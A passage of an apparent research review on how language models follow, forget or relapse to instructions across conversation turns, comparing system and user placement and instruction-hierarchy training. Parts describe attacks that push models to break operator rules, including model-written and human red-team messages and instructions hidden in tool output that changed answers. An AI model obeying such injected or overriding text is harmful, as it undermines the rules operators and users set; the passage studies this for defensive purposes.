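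In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) found that relapse doesn't require a habit. The scripts in this coding test contain only user messages. The user asks for several extra functions in a program and then withdraws one request, and the model writes a single program at the end. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of its programs when there were two such requests, 23.8% when there were five, and 40.3% when there were eight. Relapse was present as soon as the user withdrew the request and did not grow measurably over later turns.

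The model had written no earlier programs to imitate, so the text of the old request was enough to cause a relapse, perhaps helped by the similar requests still in force. By turn 41 of the replacement regime in SEQUOR, the transcript contains four cancelled rules as well as the replies written under them. Rewriting the replies would not remove the interference from the cancelled rules. That interference may matter less for stronger models, since Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code each wrote about 600 programs without relapsing.

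Varshney and Yadav also tried to eliminate relapse through training. They first taught Llama to list the current and cancelled rules before each reply. In conversations with familiar types of rules, the model then gave the correct list 92% of the time. But in a second set of conversations, which included unfamiliar types, its relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. Training on single-turn rule-following alone also raised relapse, to 16.4%, while persistence rose from 79.9% to 84.7%. Improving a model's rule-following may therefore make it worse at dropping cancelled rules.

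A further round of training, which used the model's own relapses as examples of bad replies and its correct replies as good ones, cut the relapse rate to 9.4%. The model's lists were no more accurate than before, so the improvement came from the model acting on them more often. The full training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a common single-turn test of instruction following, by 6.5 points.

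### Stating a rule once or every turn

If a rule fades as newer text arrives, the user can restate it. *DIAL* (2026) compares giving a prompt only in the first user message with repeating it in every one. The prompt asks Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, to express a concept. The test covers 100 concepts, each in a ten-turn conversation, and two other models score how strongly the replies express the concept, from 0 to 2.

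When the prompt was given only once, the average score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10. Replies without any prompt scored 0.16. When the prompt was repeated every turn, the score at turn 10 was 1.27. Relative to the no-prompt baseline, repeating the prompt preserved about 87% of the initial effect, while giving it once preserved about 3%.

Some of this decline may not be decay, because the model may have read the prompt as applying to only one answer. The score fell by more than half in one turn, which fits that reading. In SEQUOR, where the wording says the rule covers every reply, the average loss for one rule was 26 points over the whole conversation. The comparison with and without repetition therefore shows that repetition works, but it probably overstates how quickly a clearly worded rule would fade if it were not repeated.

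Distance from the instruction can't explain all the fading in this experiment. The paper's own method adds a small component that adjusts the model's internal state towards the instruction at every token, so the instruction never gets further away. Its score still fell from 1.55 to 0.69 over the ten turns. It also scored lower at turns 2 to 10 than on the same questions asked alone, so the earlier conversation was weakening its effect. The researchers had trained this component only on single replies. The score of another version, trained with earlier turns in the context, declined much less.

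Repeating rules is harder when they change, because the reminder has to change too. Varshney and Yadav tested updated reminders by putting a list of the current rules before every user message. Persistence in the untrained Llama rose from 79.9% to 87.7%, while relapse changed little, from 13.0% to 14.8%. When the list also included the cancelled rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0%.

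Mentioning a cancelled rule can also reduce relapse. In Zhu's coding test, a one-sentence note recording the withdrawal cut relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. The models and tasks differ from those in the test that repeated a list before every message, and a single note is a much weaker reminder of the old rule. A note that described what to do instead cut relapse further, to 4.7%. A user who no longer wants bullet points may therefore do better to ask for plain paragraphs than to keep telling the model not to use bullets.

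## The same instruction placed in the system message and in a user message

A fair test of whether an instruction's source matters puts the same sentence in either the system message or the user's first message. The most complete test of this kind, which reports results for every turn, used voice assistants instead of text chatbots.

### Ten speaking styles over four turns

In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) tested spoken language models, which take in speech and answer in speech, by asking each model to keep one speaking style for the whole conversation. The ten styles cover emotion (sad, happy, angry or neutral), accent (North American or Indian English), volume (loud or quiet) and speed (fast or slow). In the main experiment, the first user message contained the style instruction and an opening question such as "How can I fight off sleepiness?"

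To simulate the user, GPT-5 mini reads a transcript of each reply and writes a short answer, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. Each style has 100 opening topics, so each tested model has 1,000 conversations of four replies.

Classifiers label the emotion and accent of every reply. The accent labels closely matched those of human listeners (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the emotion labels matched only moderately (0.48). For speed and volume, a program compares the reply with the same model's neutral reading of the same text. A "fast" reply passes if it has more words per minute than the neutral reading, so a model whose speed is unaffected by the instruction will pass roughly half the time.

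Lin and colleagues write the compliance rate at turn j as IF_j. Their degradation rate D is the average loss since the first reply:

D = [max(IF₁ − IF₂, 0) + max(IF₁ − IF₃, 0) + max(IF₁ − IF₄, 0)] / 3

GPT-4o mini spoke sadly in 85% of its first replies, 32% of its second, 18% of its third and 9% of its fourth. Its losses from the first reply are therefore 53, 67 and 76 points, and D, their average, is 65.3. D can't exceed the starting score, so models that fail from the outset get a misleadingly low D. Step-Audio 2 mini, an open-weight model, has a D of 1.0 for anger because it sounded angry in 1% of its first replies. D also counts random drops below the starting score but ignores random rises above it, so noise alone can make it positive.

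None of the five models, all from 2024 or 2025, kept every style. Compliance with the sadness instruction fell in all of them, from 72% to 51% in Google's Gemini Live and from 78% to 45% in GPT-4o. Gemini Live kept the Indian accent in every reply and GPT-4o kept it in 97% of its fourth replies, but GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 89% to 26%. The models often failed to speak loudly even in the first turn, when they scored between 38% and 77%. They were more consistent at speaking quietly, and only Gemini Live lost more than ten points.

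Adherence to instructions to sound happy or use a North American accent hardly declined, probably because these are the models' defaults. In the speed and volume conversations, where nobody had asked for an emotion, more than 90% of each model's replies sounded happy or neutral.

Lin and colleagues also built a comparison system from a text model and a separate speech synthesiser, and repeated the style instruction to the synthesiser at every turn. Its D was at most 3 points for any emotion, so the decline in the other models probably isn't due to later turns being harder to say in a sad or angry voice.

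### System placement against user placement

For the placement test, Lin and colleagues moved five of the instructions into the system message. An appendix gives the results by turn for three models. The table shows compliance rates at the first and fourth replies, along with the drop in percentage points and the share retained, both calculated from those rates. A dash replaces the share retained where the starting rate was 5% or less, because the share would not be meaningful.

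| Model | Style | System, turn 1 → 4 | Drop | Retained | User, turn 1 → 4 | Drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Anger | 5% → 0% | 5 | – | 30.5% → 8.4% | 22.1 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Sadness | 39% → 12.2% | 26.8 | 31% | 78% → 45% | 33 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Indian accent | 50% → 5.6% | 44.4 | 11% | 100% → 97% | 3 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Fast | 62% → 62.1% | −0.1 | 100% | 89% → 81% | 8 | 91% |
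| GPT-4o | Slow | 56% → 39.5% | 16.5 | 71% | 100% → 86.9% | 13.1 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | Anger | 3% → 0% | 3 | – | 39% → 1% | 38 | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Sadness | 33% → 2% | 31 | 6% | 85% → 9% | 76 | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | Indian accent | 0% → 2% | −2 | – | 89% → 26% | 63 | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | Fast | 54% → 62% | −8 | 115% | 87% → 80% | 7 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | Slow | 62% → 47% | 15 | 76% | 99% → 69.7% | 29.3 | 70% |
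| Step-Audio 2 mini | Anger | 0% → 0% | 0 | – | 1% → 0% | 1 | – |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Sadness | 4% → 1% | 3 | – | 17% → 1% | 16 | 6% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Indian accent | 32% → 30% | 2 | 94% | 32% → 28% | 4 | 88% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Fast | 79% → 73% | 6 | 92% | 89% → 62% | 27 | 70% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Slow | 50% → 50% | 0 | 100% | 81% → 42% | 39 | 52% |

The two placements differed most in the first reply, where the user placement averaged 68% and the system placement 35%. The user placement started higher in 14 of the 15 pairs and tied in the other. By the fourth reply, the averages were 42% and 26%. The user placement had lost about 25 points and the system placement about 10, but the user placement was still higher.

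The models differ in ways the averages don't show, and chance distorts the speed scores. Comparing the "fast" and "slow" instructions corrects for chance. If a model ignored them, the same share of its replies would be faster than its neutral reading under either instruction. The gap between the two shares therefore measures the instruction's effect, and it equals the fast score plus the slow score minus 100. With the instruction in the system message, 62.1% of GPT-4o's fourth replies were faster than neutral under "fast" and 60.5% were under "slow". The gap is 1.6 points, so the instruction had almost no effect at that point.

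| Model | Placement | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | System | 18 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | User | 89 | 83 | 83 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | System | 16 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | User | 86 | 70 | 64 | 50 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | System | 29 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | User | 70 | 31 | 13 | 4 |

With about 100 conversations per instruction, each gap has a standard error of up to 7 points.

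In GPT-4o, an instruction in the system message has a smaller initial effect than the same instruction in a user message, and that effect also decays faster as a share of its starting size. The speed gap disappeared by the third reply when the instruction was in the system message, while about three quarters of the initial gap remained when it was in the user message. The accent result is stronger evidence because GPT-4o almost never uses an Indian accent unprompted. With the instruction in the system message, GPT-4o used the accent in half of its first replies and retained only 11% of that rate, compared with 97% of the initial rate when the instruction was in the user message.

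Step-Audio 2 mini shows the reverse for speed. In the user message, the instruction had a strong effect on the first reply and almost none on the fourth, while in the system message it had a weaker effect that lasted. By the fourth reply, the system placement was ahead by 19 points, or about two standard errors. This model's accent scores are of little use because about 23% of its replies are classed as Indian English even when no accent is requested.

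The GPT-4o mini results don't settle which placement decays faster. Instructions in the system message had so little effect at the first turn that there was little to decay. The exception was sadness, where the effect nearly vanished in both placements. The test therefore clearly shows that these models follow style instructions less well in the system message than in a user message, but it doesn't show a general difference in how quickly compliance fades.

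Distance can't explain the low start, because both placements are close to the first reply. Lin and colleagues don't identify a cause. Developers may have trained these models to change their voice mostly in response to users. Qin and colleagues similarly suggest that text models' ability to follow system messages depends more on how developers construct the training data than on the role marker. If the simulated user spoke the instruction aloud while the system message contained it as text, the test also changed the medium, which may have affected the result.

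### Attention and recall

Lin and colleagues also measured the share of Step-Audio 2 mini's attention that went to the speed instructions in the user message. For "slow", it fell from 8.55% in the first reply to 1.70%, 0.90% and 0.59% in the next three. For "fast", it fell from 8.30% to 0.56%. They attribute the decay in instruction-following to attention dilution, and the speed gap did shrink from 70 points to 4 over the same turns.

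This is a correlation in one model, and Xiang's finding that raw attention weights poorly predict fading applies here too. Lin and colleagues don't report the same attention figures for the system placement, where the speed gap stayed near 20 points. If attention to the instruction fell just as far there, dilution would be a poor explanation for the collapse in the user placement.

The models could usually still recall the instruction. Before every reply except the first, Lin and colleagues asked the model to restate the style. The three commercial models did so correctly at least 93% of the time. GPT-4o mini restated the sadness instruction every time, even though its adherence to that instruction fell steeply. Step-Audio 2 mini's recall rates were lower, between 55% and 89%.

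Asking the model to recall the rule also reduced the decay. Averaged over the four styles tested (Indian accent, sadness, fast and slow), D fell from 35 points to 12 in GPT-4o mini, from 10 to 5 in GPT-4o and from 8 to 6 in Gemini Live, but stayed at about 18 in Step-Audio 2 mini. The recall questions were part of the conversation, so each correct answer repeated the rule just before the next reply. The improvement may therefore come from this repetition rather than from recall itself.

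### An instruction that arrives one turn later

A supplementary experiment in *Style Amnesia* gives some evidence about instructions given in later user messages. The user asks for one style in the first message and a different one in the second. The second instruction can then be compared with the same instruction given at the start, counting replies from the point where each is given.

GPT-4o's sad speech declined similarly whether the instruction came in the first message (78%, 65% and 44% of its first three replies) or the second (82%, 55% and 40%). Gemini Live followed the later instruction more consistently, at 66%, 61% and 64%, against 72%, 54% and 47% for the earlier one. The Indian accent lasted slightly better when the user asked for it at the start. Gemini Live then kept it in every reply, but fell to 91% by the third reply when it replaced a North American accent. GPT-4o fell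 to 98% when asked at the start and 93% when asked later.

The accent results could reflect either decay or a return to the cancelled rule, because the North American accent is both the cancelled rule and the models' default. A delay of one turn is also far too short to test the pattern in SEQUOR, where rules given after forty turns seemed to decay sooner than rules given at the start.

Adding a rule reduced compliance more than replacing one did. When the user asked GPT-4o for an Indian accent in the first message and for slow speech in the second, accent compliance fell to 70% by the fourth reply, compared with 97% when the accent was the only request. SEQUOR found a similar drop when users added rules over time. How fast a rule appears to decay can therefore depend on what else the user asks for, even when the new request doesn't contradict it.

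### The same 160 rules in two places

Text models don't show the same consistent preference for user messages. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026), Eliav gave five of them a block of rules for a short essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message before the essay task. When the rules were in the user's message, the system prompt was empty. The rules set things like the number of paragraphs, the exact closing sentence, and words to include or avoid, so a program could check every one.

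With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message changed the share of rules obeyed as follows:

| Model | Effect of user placement |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The evidence for Qwen 27B is weak. Each placement had only 80 replies with 160 rules, so an interval narrow enough to make a 1.8-point difference look reliable must have been calculated as if every rule in a reply were a separate observation. Rules in the same reply can fail together, for instance when the essay breaks off early, so the real uncertainty is larger. Gemini's result may partly reflect broken output, because some of its replies to long rule lists contained no essay, only fragments of what looked like internal rule-checking.

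In this experiment, compliance falls as the number of rules rises from 10 to 160. Eliav calls this "decay", but each test has only one reply, so it measures starting compliance rather than decay over turns.

### Role and position in text models

Comparisons of system and user messages often change the text's position as well as its role. To separate the two effects, Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, inserted a note recommending a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The note appeared at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or after the answer options. The first two placements are at almost the same position, so they differ mainly in role. More errors mean the note had more influence.

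In Qwen3.5-27B, the note caused slightly fewer errors in the system message than at the top of the user message. The difference was 3.4 points when the note only stated a claim and 5.6 points when it also gave a false argument for the claim. Moving the note within the user message had larger effects. Placing it after the options instead of before the question increased errors by 7.8 points for the claim alone and reduced them by 27.3 points for the claim with an argument.

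These notes are advice about one question, not standing rules, but they still suggest that the 50-point gaps in GPT-4o mini's voice are not a general drawback of the system role. Ni also kept position nearly constant and found a role effect of only a few points.

Larger role effects appear in text models when instructions compete. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put an operator's policy either in the real system message or in a user message that labelled it as the operator's, and had another source give a conflicting instruction. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 26 combinations. When the policy came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, every combination followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 points.

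Role may not be the cause even there. The models' chat formats put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy in that message sits beside them, while a policy in the user message comes after them. The loss disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. When the policy came last, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in the developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled user text. So within one model family, the higher-ranked role can help or hurt, depending on the task and the policy's position.

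*SCOPE* (2025) placed the same working guidelines in either an agent's system prompt or its user prompt and ran it on GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks. With the guidelines in the user prompt, the agent made fewer errors during the tasks (1,000 against 1,461) but also gave fewer correct answers (41.2% against 46.1%). The paper suggests that the agent followed guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring too soon. The accuracy gap is weak evidence for this because it corresponds to only eight answers out of 165 (68 correct against 76). Neither measure shows directly how often the agent followed the guidelines, or whether it followed them less as the task went on.

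No published experiment appears to have moved one rule between the system message, the first user message and a later user message of a text chatbot and reported numerical compliance for every turn. Li and colleagues tested two placements but published the results only as a plot, and Qin and colleagues measured attention rather than compliance. SEQUOR's 200 one-rule conversations already have prepared questions and a judge, so an experimenter could make much of the missing comparison just by rerunning them with the opening rule in the system message.

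## System and user instructions in conflict, and what hierarchy training changes

In most of the placement tests above, nobody contradicted the instruction. In practice, a user may ask for something that the operator's rule forbids, and developers train models to follow the operator when that happens. This training is the main reason to expect operators' rules to outlast users' rules.

### How models learn to rank instructions

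Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared language models to an operating system that gives every program full privileges. They proposed that a model should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Their ranking had three levels: system messages, user messages and tool outputs. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the ranking to five levels, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first with example replies and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For some conflicts, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

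Later methods differ in how they teach the ranking. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's input. Normally, a marker at the start of a message indicates its role. According to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), ISE uses a separate embedding for each level of the hierarchy, so every token carries a label for its role. In principle, this keeps the label equally close to every word, even in a long message.

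*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples in which the system and user prompts either agree or conflict. The model reasons about how the two prompts relate before it answers, and a program scores the answer.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses harder conflicts. Each task has a simple rule from a higher-ranking role, such as a ban on a particular word, and a message from a lower-ranking role meant to make the model break it. A second model writes that message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it if the attack fails. The dataset also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

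After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers got the model to break the rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. In multi-turn conversations, its score rose from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted.

### What the training leaves out

Guo and colleagues define the ideal behaviour by starting with every possible reply and working down the ranking. If B is the set of replies that the higher-ranking roles still allow, and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then:

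- if some replies are in both B and C, the model should choose from those
- if there are none, the model should ignore the conflicting instructions and choose from B

Suppose the operator requires capital letters. If the user asks for French, the model should write French in capitals. If the user asks for lower case, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should keep to capitals.

Under this definition, the model must also follow a compatible rule from the user, however long ago the user stated it. But the program checks only the higher-ranking rule when assigning reward, because the attacker keeps rewriting the lower-ranking message. When the operator and user conflict, the model therefore earns no extra reward for also following the user's compatible requests.

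Rank also doesn't protect a user's rule from the user's own later messages, which have the same authority. It can protect the rule only from lower-ranking text, such as instructions hidden in a web page the model reads.

All these methods target conflicts between instructions. If a model stops replying in French after thirty turns without anyone asking it to, there are no competing instructions to rank. Training might still help the model follow a system rule in that case, if it makes the model give system text more weight in general, but that would be a side effect. It is even less clear why training would help the model follow a user's rule. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5 Mini scored slightly lower on a measure of user preference (40%, down from 46%) and won fewer comparisons against an older OpenAI model (66%, down from 71%). Neither test measures whether a model keeps following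 standing rules, but the results are a reason not to assume that hierarchy training improves obedience to users.

### A contradiction in one turn or in both

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on conflicting instructions, including some conflicts that span two turns. In one example, the system message requires at least three placeholders in square brackets, such as [date], but the user asks for a joke with exactly two placeholders in curly braces. A scripted first reply obeys the user. The user then asks for a version with a sad ending, and the researchers grade only the tested model's reply to this second request.

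The second request doesn't mention placeholders in the first-turn conflict, but it repeats the demand for curly braces in the both-turns conflict. The correct reply uses square brackets in both cases.

The researchers also tried milder versions. The table shows how often the second reply obeyed the system rule, with averages for six of the models.

| What contradicts the system rule | Six models | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
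|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and there is no earlier turn | 83.5% | 86.7% | 73.7% |
| Nothing, after one earlier turn | 79.6% | 86.8% | 69.5% |
| The earlier reply | 68.9% | 78.1% | 57.2% |
| The earlier user message and reply | 59.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% |
| Both user messages and the earlier reply | 17.7% | 28.6% | 6.3% |

A contradiction earlier in the conversation lowers average compliance by 20 points. About half of that drop comes from the scripted reply alone, which is a case of in-context reinforcement. Repeating the contradiction in the newest message lowers compliance by another 42 points.

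Recency bias could explain the larger drop, but so could repetition, since the both-turns conflict states the user's demand twice. The single-turn test helps separate these explanations because it has no history and only one contradiction, in the newest message. The same six models averaged 28% on that test. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the newest contradiction, while the earlier one makes it somewhat larger. The comparison is approximate because the requests differ and some of the two-turn tests use a stricter system message.

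Models may also learn recency bias partly from training. When the newest user message contained the correct rule and the earlier turn contradicted it, the six models followed the rule 84.2% of the time, close to the 85.9% they scored with no history or system message. Zhang and colleagues note that instruction tuning usually teaches models to follow the latest request when users change their minds. A model without strong hierarchy training may also follow a user's newer instruction over an operator's older one.

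### Why a multi-turn score can rise

IHEval's overall score for multi-turn conflict is the average of the first-turn and both-turns conflicts. GPT-4o's overall score of 51.0%, for instance, is midway between its 73.2% and 28.6%, apart from rounding. The single-turn score includes no such easy cases, since the message being answered always contains the contradiction. The averages for all 13 models, calculated from the published scores, show the effect:

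| Test | Compliance with the system rule |
|---|---|
| Single-turn conflict | 23.1% |
| Multi-turn, first turn only | 48.2% |
| Multi-turn, both turns | 14.2% |
| Multi-turn, overall | 31.2% |

The overall score is 8 points higher in multi-turn conflict than in single-turn conflict, even though compliance when a new contradiction appears is 9 points lower. Eleven of the 13 models scored higher on multi-turn conflict.

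This affects how to read *IHDec*, a June 2026 paper in which Liu and colleagues reran the test on models with and without hierarchy training. They argue that existing training methods fail to maintain the hierarchy over several turns. The table gives their results.

| Model | Conflict, single-turn | Conflict, multi-turn | No conflict, single-turn | No conflict, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 31.2% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
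| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% | 42.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 25.8% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

Ordinary Llama appears to obey the system rule twice as often when the conversation is longer, probably because of averaging. If Llama obeyed the rule 50% of the time after an old contradiction and 12% of the time after a fresh one, its average would be 31%. The paper uses both settings but doesn't explain how it combines them. Zhang and colleagues also found a smaller rise for this model, from 14.5% to 20.1%.

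The same averaging makes ISE's fall more serious than it looks, because the easier cases should have raised its score. ISE was 12 points ahead of ordinary Llama in single-turn conflicts and 19 points behind in multi-turn ones. But the ISE version of Llama was also bad at following rules that nobody contradicted, so its low score isn't only due to a failure to rank instructions. Dividing each conflict score by the matching no-conflict score roughly corrects for this. From single-turn to multi-turn conflicts, ISE still falls from 64% to 35%, while ordinary Llama rises from 23% to 47%.

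VerIH shows no such collapse. Its lead over ordinary Qwen3-8B grew from 20 points to 26, and in multi-turn conflicts it beat the paper's own method on that model, 51.7% to 41.9%. Guo and colleagues' 11-point gain on multi-turn conflicts is further evidence that hierarchy training can work beyond one turn. The evidence for a general collapse therefore comes only from ISE, which was tested on one small model. VerIH's average could still hide a drop in the both-turns half, which only separate scores would show.

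Training also improved results in multi-turn conflicts, where a written explanation of the ranking made little difference. When Liu and colleagues added the explanation to Qwen3-8B's system prompt, its score in single-turn conflicts rose to 48.9%, about the same as with VerIH, but its score in multi-turn conflicts rose only from 25.8% to 27.5%. A developer who tested the explanation only on single messages would therefore overestimate how well it works in multi-turn conversations.

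### Two turns are not a long conversation

IHEval's multi-turn test has one scripted exchange before the graded reply, so it can measure how a contradiction affects the next answer but not whether a rule holds over thirty turns. Attention dilution has had little chance to weaken the rule, which is still close to the reply. Most of the failures also aren't decay in the strict sense, because models already break the system rule in a single turn when the user contradicts it.

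The two rows without a contradiction come nearest to measuring decay. Adding one exchange that didn't contradict the system rule lowered average compliance from 83.5% to 79.6%, though GPT-4o's score didn't fall. Part of the average drop may come from a misunderstanding about scope, since "your response must contain at least 3 placeholders" could refer to one reply. When the system message said that every response in the conversation must follow the rule, average compliance across the 13 models rose from 41.0% to 55.4% in the first-turn conflict, but only from 12.3% to 16.1% in the both-turns conflict. Clearer wording therefore raises compliance more when the user contradicted the rule only in an earlier turn than when the latest turn contradicts it too.

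Over a longer conversation, a user instruction that contradicts the system rule at turn 1 might lose its force as newer text arrives, or it might become entrenched as the model produces more replies that follow it. An experimenter could test this by placing the contradiction at turn 1 and grading the replies at turns 2, 10 and 30. In a separate set of conversations, the same contradiction could first appear at turn 30. If models resisted it less often there than at turn 1, that would be direct evidence that the system rule loses authority over time.

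### Measuring influence by deleting text

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for the multi-turn failures, which they call role-influence inversion. They measure how much each role's text affects the next token by deleting all of that text and comparing the model's predictions. If P is the set of next-token probabilities with the full transcript, Q is the set after the deletion, and M is their average, the influence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q:

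JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the first probability times the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. The JSD is 0 if the deletion doesn't change the probabilities and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if P and Q have no tokens in common.

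In the ISE model's successful single-turn replies, the system message generally influenced the first token more than the user's text did. In multi-turn conversations, the system message lost this lead even in successful replies, which the paper interprets as a loss of control by the system message.

This reading has a problem because deleting the user's text also deletes the task. Suppose the system message requires capital letters and the user asks for a paragraph about tea. Given both messages, the model is certain to begin with "TEA". Without the user's message, it has no topic and begins with "HELLO". These two distributions don't overlap, so the user's influence is 0.69. Without the system message, the model begins with "TEA" 20% of the time and "Tea" 80% of the time, so the system message's influence is 0.42. The user has more influence by this measure, even though the model fully obeys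 the system message.

The paper's data support the objection. Its method intervenes whenever a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one. Even without any conflict, the intervention was active 55.5% of the time in single-turn conversations and 77.7% in multi-turn ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to content-dense user messages. The rate rises to 98.5% when the user contradicts the system message in both turns, so the measure does detect something relevant. But a longer conversation also contains more user text to delete, which could raise the user's influence without the system message losing any authority.

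A cleaner version would delete only the contradicting sentence and keep the task. That would be fairly easy with IHEval's prompts, which add the conflicting formatting rule to an otherwise ordinary request.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether recency explains the inversion. When they moved the system prompt to immediately before the reply, lower-ranking text still had disproportionate influence in the failed cases. This is evidence that recency doesn't cause the high influence scores, though the paper's introduction attributes them to recency bias. The test doesn't resolve the objection about the task, because the model needs the user's message to write about tea wherever the system prompt is.

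The method can be useful even if influence isn't the same as authority. It shifts the next-token prediction towards what the model would predict without the overly influential text, and away from what it would predict without the higher-ranking text. On ordinary Llama, this raised compliance from 31.2% to 50.7% in multi-turn conflicts, and slightly when there was no conflict.

The training also helped with a rule stated by a user. In this test, the user asks the model to keep some test scores secret and later requests a report for which the scores would be useful. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.3%. The paper doesn't establish why the training helped here, since its method ranks roles and doesn't determine which of two messages from the same user to follow.

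### Rules that win whichever role states them

Some conflicts depend more on what the rules ask for than on who states them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- using certain keywords or avoiding them
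- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than two

The two rules in each pair were tested in both arrangements, with one in the system message and the other in the user message. Every test had a single turn.

The six models obeyed a rule between 75% and 91% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it. When the user contradicted a system rule, average compliance with that rule ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o complied 40.8% of the time, so size alone didn't prevent the drop.

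The researchers then put both rules in the user message to find out which one each model preferred when neither had a higher rank. Their bias score is:

bias = (share following rule A − share following rule B) / (share following rule A + share following rule B)

If a model writes in lower case 60% of the time, in capitals 20% of the time, and mixes them otherwise, its bias towards lower case is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 0.5. All six models were biased towards lower case over capitals, texts of at least ten sentences over short ones, and avoiding keywords over using them. On word count, Qwen was strongly biased towards fewer than 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B was biased towards more than 300.

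These preferences can distort a comparison between operators and users. If an experimenter always puts "use capitals" in the system message and "use lower case" in the user message, the operator will look weak partly because models prefer lower case. Swapping the two instructions would make the operator look stronger. The same bias could affect tests of decay, since a model would probably follow a rule that matches its preferences for longer, whichever message contains it.

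Geng and colleagues also claim that models give more weight to social authority than to the system role. They put both rules in one user message and attributed them to sources such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of experts. Qwen followed the majority's rule 47.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a system rule. But a model that ignored the labels and picked one rule at random would score up to 50%, so Qwen's result isn't good evidence that it favors consensus. GPT-4o mini's 61.5% is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53.2%, but it scored 75.6% with the rules in one order and 30.8% in the other. Order made little difference in most of the other cases, which suggests that recency within a single message usually has little effect.

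A follow-up, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would follow the system rule, the user's rule or neither. The probes could separate these outcomes early in processing, and conflicts between system and user formed a distinct pattern. The paper concludes that the model detects the conflict but lacks a stable rule for resolving it in the system's favour. If so, these failures differ from those in which the model gradually loses access to a rule. However, successful probes show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

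The researchers also tried to strengthen the authority of system instructions by adding a vector to the model's activations. This made the model follow both system and user instructions more often. Random vectors also increased compliance, so the experiment didn't identify a mechanism for authority.

Newer models resolve single-turn conflicts far better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations and found average compliance of 84.6% when a user challenged a system rule. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. The rules and scoring differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so comparing the two papers' figures gives only a rough measure of progress.

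The wording of the system message still affected compliance, which rose from an average of 78.3% to 93.2% when the message told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The researchers used one user turn per test and say that conflicts across several turns need separate study.

They also tested conflicts in which the user has the higher rank and the competing instruction is hidden in a tool's output. Average compliance was lower, at 69.6%, and the tool output changed the language or format of the answer in about half of those tests. The attacks differ from the ones on system rules, so the gap can't be attributed to rank alone. Still, a user of an agent can't count on the hierarchy to protect their instructions as well as it protects the operator's, even against tool output, which ranks below both.

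## Formats, numbers, personas and facts compared in one test

Models follow some rules more readily than others. For example, *Control Illusion* showed that they prefer lower case to capitals. The type of rule might also affect how long a model keeps following it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) compared five types of rule in one benchmark, StateTrack-Bench.

### One rule and two copies of the conversation

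Each conversation contains a single standing rule, which belongs to one of five types:

- numerical, such as an exact count or a limit
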